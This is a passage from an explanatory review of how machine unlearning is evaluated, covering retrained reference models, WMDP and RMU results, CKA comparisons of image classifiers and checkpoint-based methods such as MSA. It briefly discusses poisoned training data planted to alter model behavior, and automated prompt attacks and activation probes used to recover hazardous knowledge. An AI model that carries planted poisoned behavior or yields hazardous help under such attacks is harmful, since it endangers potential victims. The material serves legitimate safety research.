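Researchers don't always use the retrained model that a benchmark includes. Yoon and colleagues cite later studies that ran TOFU without one and counted any failure to reproduce the right answer as forgetting. In *PEBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to combine two reference points in one score for models that also process images. GPT-4 scores a description of an event 0 if it matches the truth and 1 if it matches the description from a model trained only on retained data. Gibberish or a refusal may match neither, so it has no obvious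 place on this scale.

### What should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for attempts to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would describe NPO as output suppression, RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and training a model to say "I don't know" as a form of refusal. They consider all three useful, but none guarantees that the training data has lost its influence.

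Yoon and colleagues' best example is a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model becomes better at mathematics in general, and the company then has to unlearn the data. If it teaches the model to refuse those problems, every test based on them will show success, although the model is still better at mathematics than it would have been without the data. If the retrained model lacks that extra ability, the unlearned model should lack it too, however useful it is. Poisoned data raises the same problem, since an attacker plants it to change how a model behaves elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues cite a study in which existing methods often failed to remove such behavior.

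This standard can also be more permissive than people expect. If a deleted fact also appears in the retained data, the retrained model still learns it, and a correctly unlearned model should keep it. A retrained model may also invent an answer where a careful assistant would decline. Yoon and colleagues accept both consequences. They say that a developer who wants a model not to answer questions on a subject has a different goal and should test for it separately.

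Hazardous knowledge is the main case for a goal other than matching the retrained model. Li and colleagues want to prevent a malicious user from getting help, even after tricking the model into ignoring its safety training, and the harm to victims is the same whichever documents the model learned from. Their forget set for biology was a collection of research papers, and a model retrained without those papers might still have learned much of the same material from textbooks and other articles. If the retrained model answered 60% of the dangerous questions, an unlearned model that also answered 60% would meet Yoon and colleagues' definition, but meeting it would not make the model safer.

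On this point Li and colleagues have the better argument, and Yoon and colleagues don't really dispute it. They object to the name and the claims that come with it. The name matters less than the evidence, and the two goals need different evidence. A developer who promises to delete someone's data has to show that the model resembles one that never had the data, while a developer who promises that a model cannot help with weapons has to show that the ability is gone. The second is harder in one respect, because no finite set of questions can prove that an ability is absent, whereas the retrained model gives unlearning a definite end point.

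CUT did well by the standards of WMDP. The score of Zephyr 7B, a chat model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But that small overall decline included sharp drops on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. These drops count as damage when measured from the original model, and Li and colleagues also treat them as damage because they wanted to keep introductory material.

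They also looked for knowledge the model still had but no longer expressed. Simple classifiers trained on its activations recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. On a larger model, Yi 34B, an automated attack needed fewer than 50 steps to find prompts that drew two hazardous answers from the original, but it failed against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. These tests only cover attackers who write prompts or read activations. Suppressed knowledge can return after further training, so Yoon and colleagues recommend checking whether it comes back in the unlearned model but not in a retrained one.

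### Comparing the insides of the models

An unlearned model can give the same answers as a retrained model while its internal activations remain close to the original model's. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested for this in image classifiers, where retraining is feasible. They trained a network to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, tried to remove 100 randomly chosen classes from it, and retrained a network without those classes for comparison.

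They compared networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of which images one network represents as similar matches another network's pattern, here on a scale up to 100. They computed CKA on three other sets of images: household and office objects, birds, and a mixture of photographs, paintings and drawings. The table shows the similarity to the retrained network.

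| Network | Accuracy on the forget set | Objects | Birds | Mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 89.8 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 9.9% | 87.6 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 1.0% | 91.6 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 90.7 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 68.9 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

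Plain fine-tuning on the retain set relies on the network forgetting the removed classes by itself. It worked fairly well by accuracy, which fell from 79.2% to 9.9% on those classes. But on all three sets of images, the fine-tuned network was less similar to the retrained network than the original was. SCRUB and gradient ascent moved much further away from the retrained network. Only two of the nine methods tested ended closer to it than the original was, and by no more than about three points. These were pseudo-labeling, which relabels each forgotten image with the most likely remaining class, and DUCK, which moves each forgotten image's features toward the nearest wrong class.

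Kim and colleagues think many unlearning methods take a shortcut. A classifier's last layer turns features into class names, so changing that layer can stop the network from predicting a class while leaving the features alone. When they restricted some of the methods to the last layer, the results were close to those of unlearning with the whole network.

Every unlearned network was also more similar to the original than to the retrained one, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence of failure. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights, whereas the retrained network started from scratch, and even two networks trained on identical data would not have identical features. The comparison therefore needs the similarity between two networks retrained with different seeds as a baseline. If that similarity were only 90 on the images of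 objects, the original's 89.8 would already be about as good as possible, and the drop to 87.6 after fine-tuning might mean little.

Kim and colleagues' second experiment avoids part of the problem. When 100 random classes are removed, the original and retrained networks stay similar because the retrained network learns much the same features from the remaining classes. They therefore removed the classes most like those in the test images, such as the birds, which made the two networks differ more. As they raised the number of removed classes from 100 to 300, Pseudo-labeling and DUCK kept scoring well on accuracy but became less similar to the retrained network. Random seeds alone wouldn't explain why the similarity falls as more classes are removed.

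All of this concerns whole classes of images. Kim and colleagues don't expect CKA to detect the removal of a single example, and their method does not apply directly to models that generate text.

They suggest that, without a retrained network, similarity to the original could serve as a rough sign of how much a network has unlearned. Their own results are evidence against this. Gradient ascent ruined performance on new tasks and produced features unlike those of either the original or the retrained network, so it would look like one of the most thorough methods by that measure.

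### Substitutes for the retrained model

Retraining the image classifier took about 78 hours, compared with half an hour for pseudo-labeling. Retraining a large language model is too expensive for nearly everyone. Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute if researchers state what it approximates. They suggest retraining only the stage that contained the forget set, running the whole comparison on a smaller model, or using the strongest checkpoint from before the model saw the data.

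An earlier checkpoint requires no extra training if the developer saved it. It was not trained on the forget set, but it also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards. Suppose the checkpoint answers 20% of the questions about the forget set and the retrained model would answer 30%, because later retained data contains some of the same facts. An unlearned model that matched the checkpoint would then have forgotten too much, by ten percentage points. The checkpoint would be an even worse reference point for questions about later retained data, since it never learned that material.

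Rezaei and colleagues use the earlier checkpoint to estimate a change in weights instead of as a model to imitate. They fine-tune it on the forget set, record how its weights move, and subtract a multiple of that movement from the final model:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{checkpoint + forget set}} - \theta_{\text{checkpoint}})$$

A similar term can be added to restore retained knowledge. An older method computes the movement from the final model, but that model was already trained on the forget set, so training it further on the same data may give a poor estimate of how the data originally changed the model.

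OLMo 2 7B has public checkpoints, so Rezaei and colleagues could vary how early a checkpoint they went back to. They fine-tuned the finished base model, which had been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, on TOFU's fictional author profiles or on RESTOR, a dataset of false statements about well-known people and other real subjects. On RESTOR, successful unlearning should raise accuracy, because the model could answer correctly before it was trained on the false statements. A model that refused every question would get the worst possible score.

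| Model | TOFU: closest to the retrained model's answer | TOFU: answers kept for retained authors | RESTOR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 14% | 94% | 37.6% |
| Retrained | 99% | 100% | 49.8% |
| NPO | 30% | 76% | 34.7% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 31% | 64% | 45.7% |
| MSA, 2.2 trillion | 40% | 85% | 46.2% |
| MSA, 3.7 trillion | 44% | 85% | 47.3% |
| MSA, 3.9 trillion | 45% | 83% | 47.6% |
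| MSA, last checkpoint before the forget set | 42% | 82% | 47.8% |

A checkpoint from 300 billion tokens earlier did about as well as the last one. The earliest checkpoint was clearly worse on TOFU, but on RESTOR it still recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements change the weights in a distinctive way, which can still be detected using an old checkpoint.

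It matters much more that the checkpoint comes from before training on the forget set. In another experiment, they trained a small Llama model on TOFU and then on ordinary web text. When they used the checkpoint from between the two stages, which had already been trained on the authors to be forgotten, the overlap with true answers was 0.33, close to the retrained model's 0.38. But the p-value in TOFU's test was about one in a billion, compared with 0.42 and 0.70 when they used the two checkpoints from before TOFU.

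Rezaei and colleagues don't always hold their method to the standard of the retrained model. For the books in MUSE, a membership inference attack scored 0.45 on the retrained model, close to guessing, and 0.04 on MSA with the checkpoint at 2.2 trillion tokens. They count the lower score as better than the retrained model's. By the definition they start from, it is a failure, because an attacker who reversed the rule would rank a forgotten passage and an unseen one correctly 96% of the time. With the last checkpoint before the books, the attack scored 0.37, much closer to the retrained model's 0.45.

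Text on hazardous subjects is scattered throughout pretraining, so there may be no useful checkpoint from before the model was trained on any of it. A developer can instead filter the pretraining data and train a model on what remains, as O'Brien and colleagues did in 2025. This model is a real counterfactual reference point for a second model pretrained in the same way without the filter. It shows what a model of that size and design can do without training on the removed documents, including anything it can infer from the rest.

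A filtered model is a much looser reference point for any model other than its unfiltered counterpart. If a company compares its unlearned model with a smaller filtered one, the result also reflects differences in size, data and post-training. A filter that misses some dangerous papers leaves hazardous information in the reference model, and one that discards ordinary virology makes an unlearning method that kept it look as if it removed too little. Li and colleagues point out that most users have no say in what goes into pretraining, so almost only developers can create this reference model, and they have to decide to do so before training begins.
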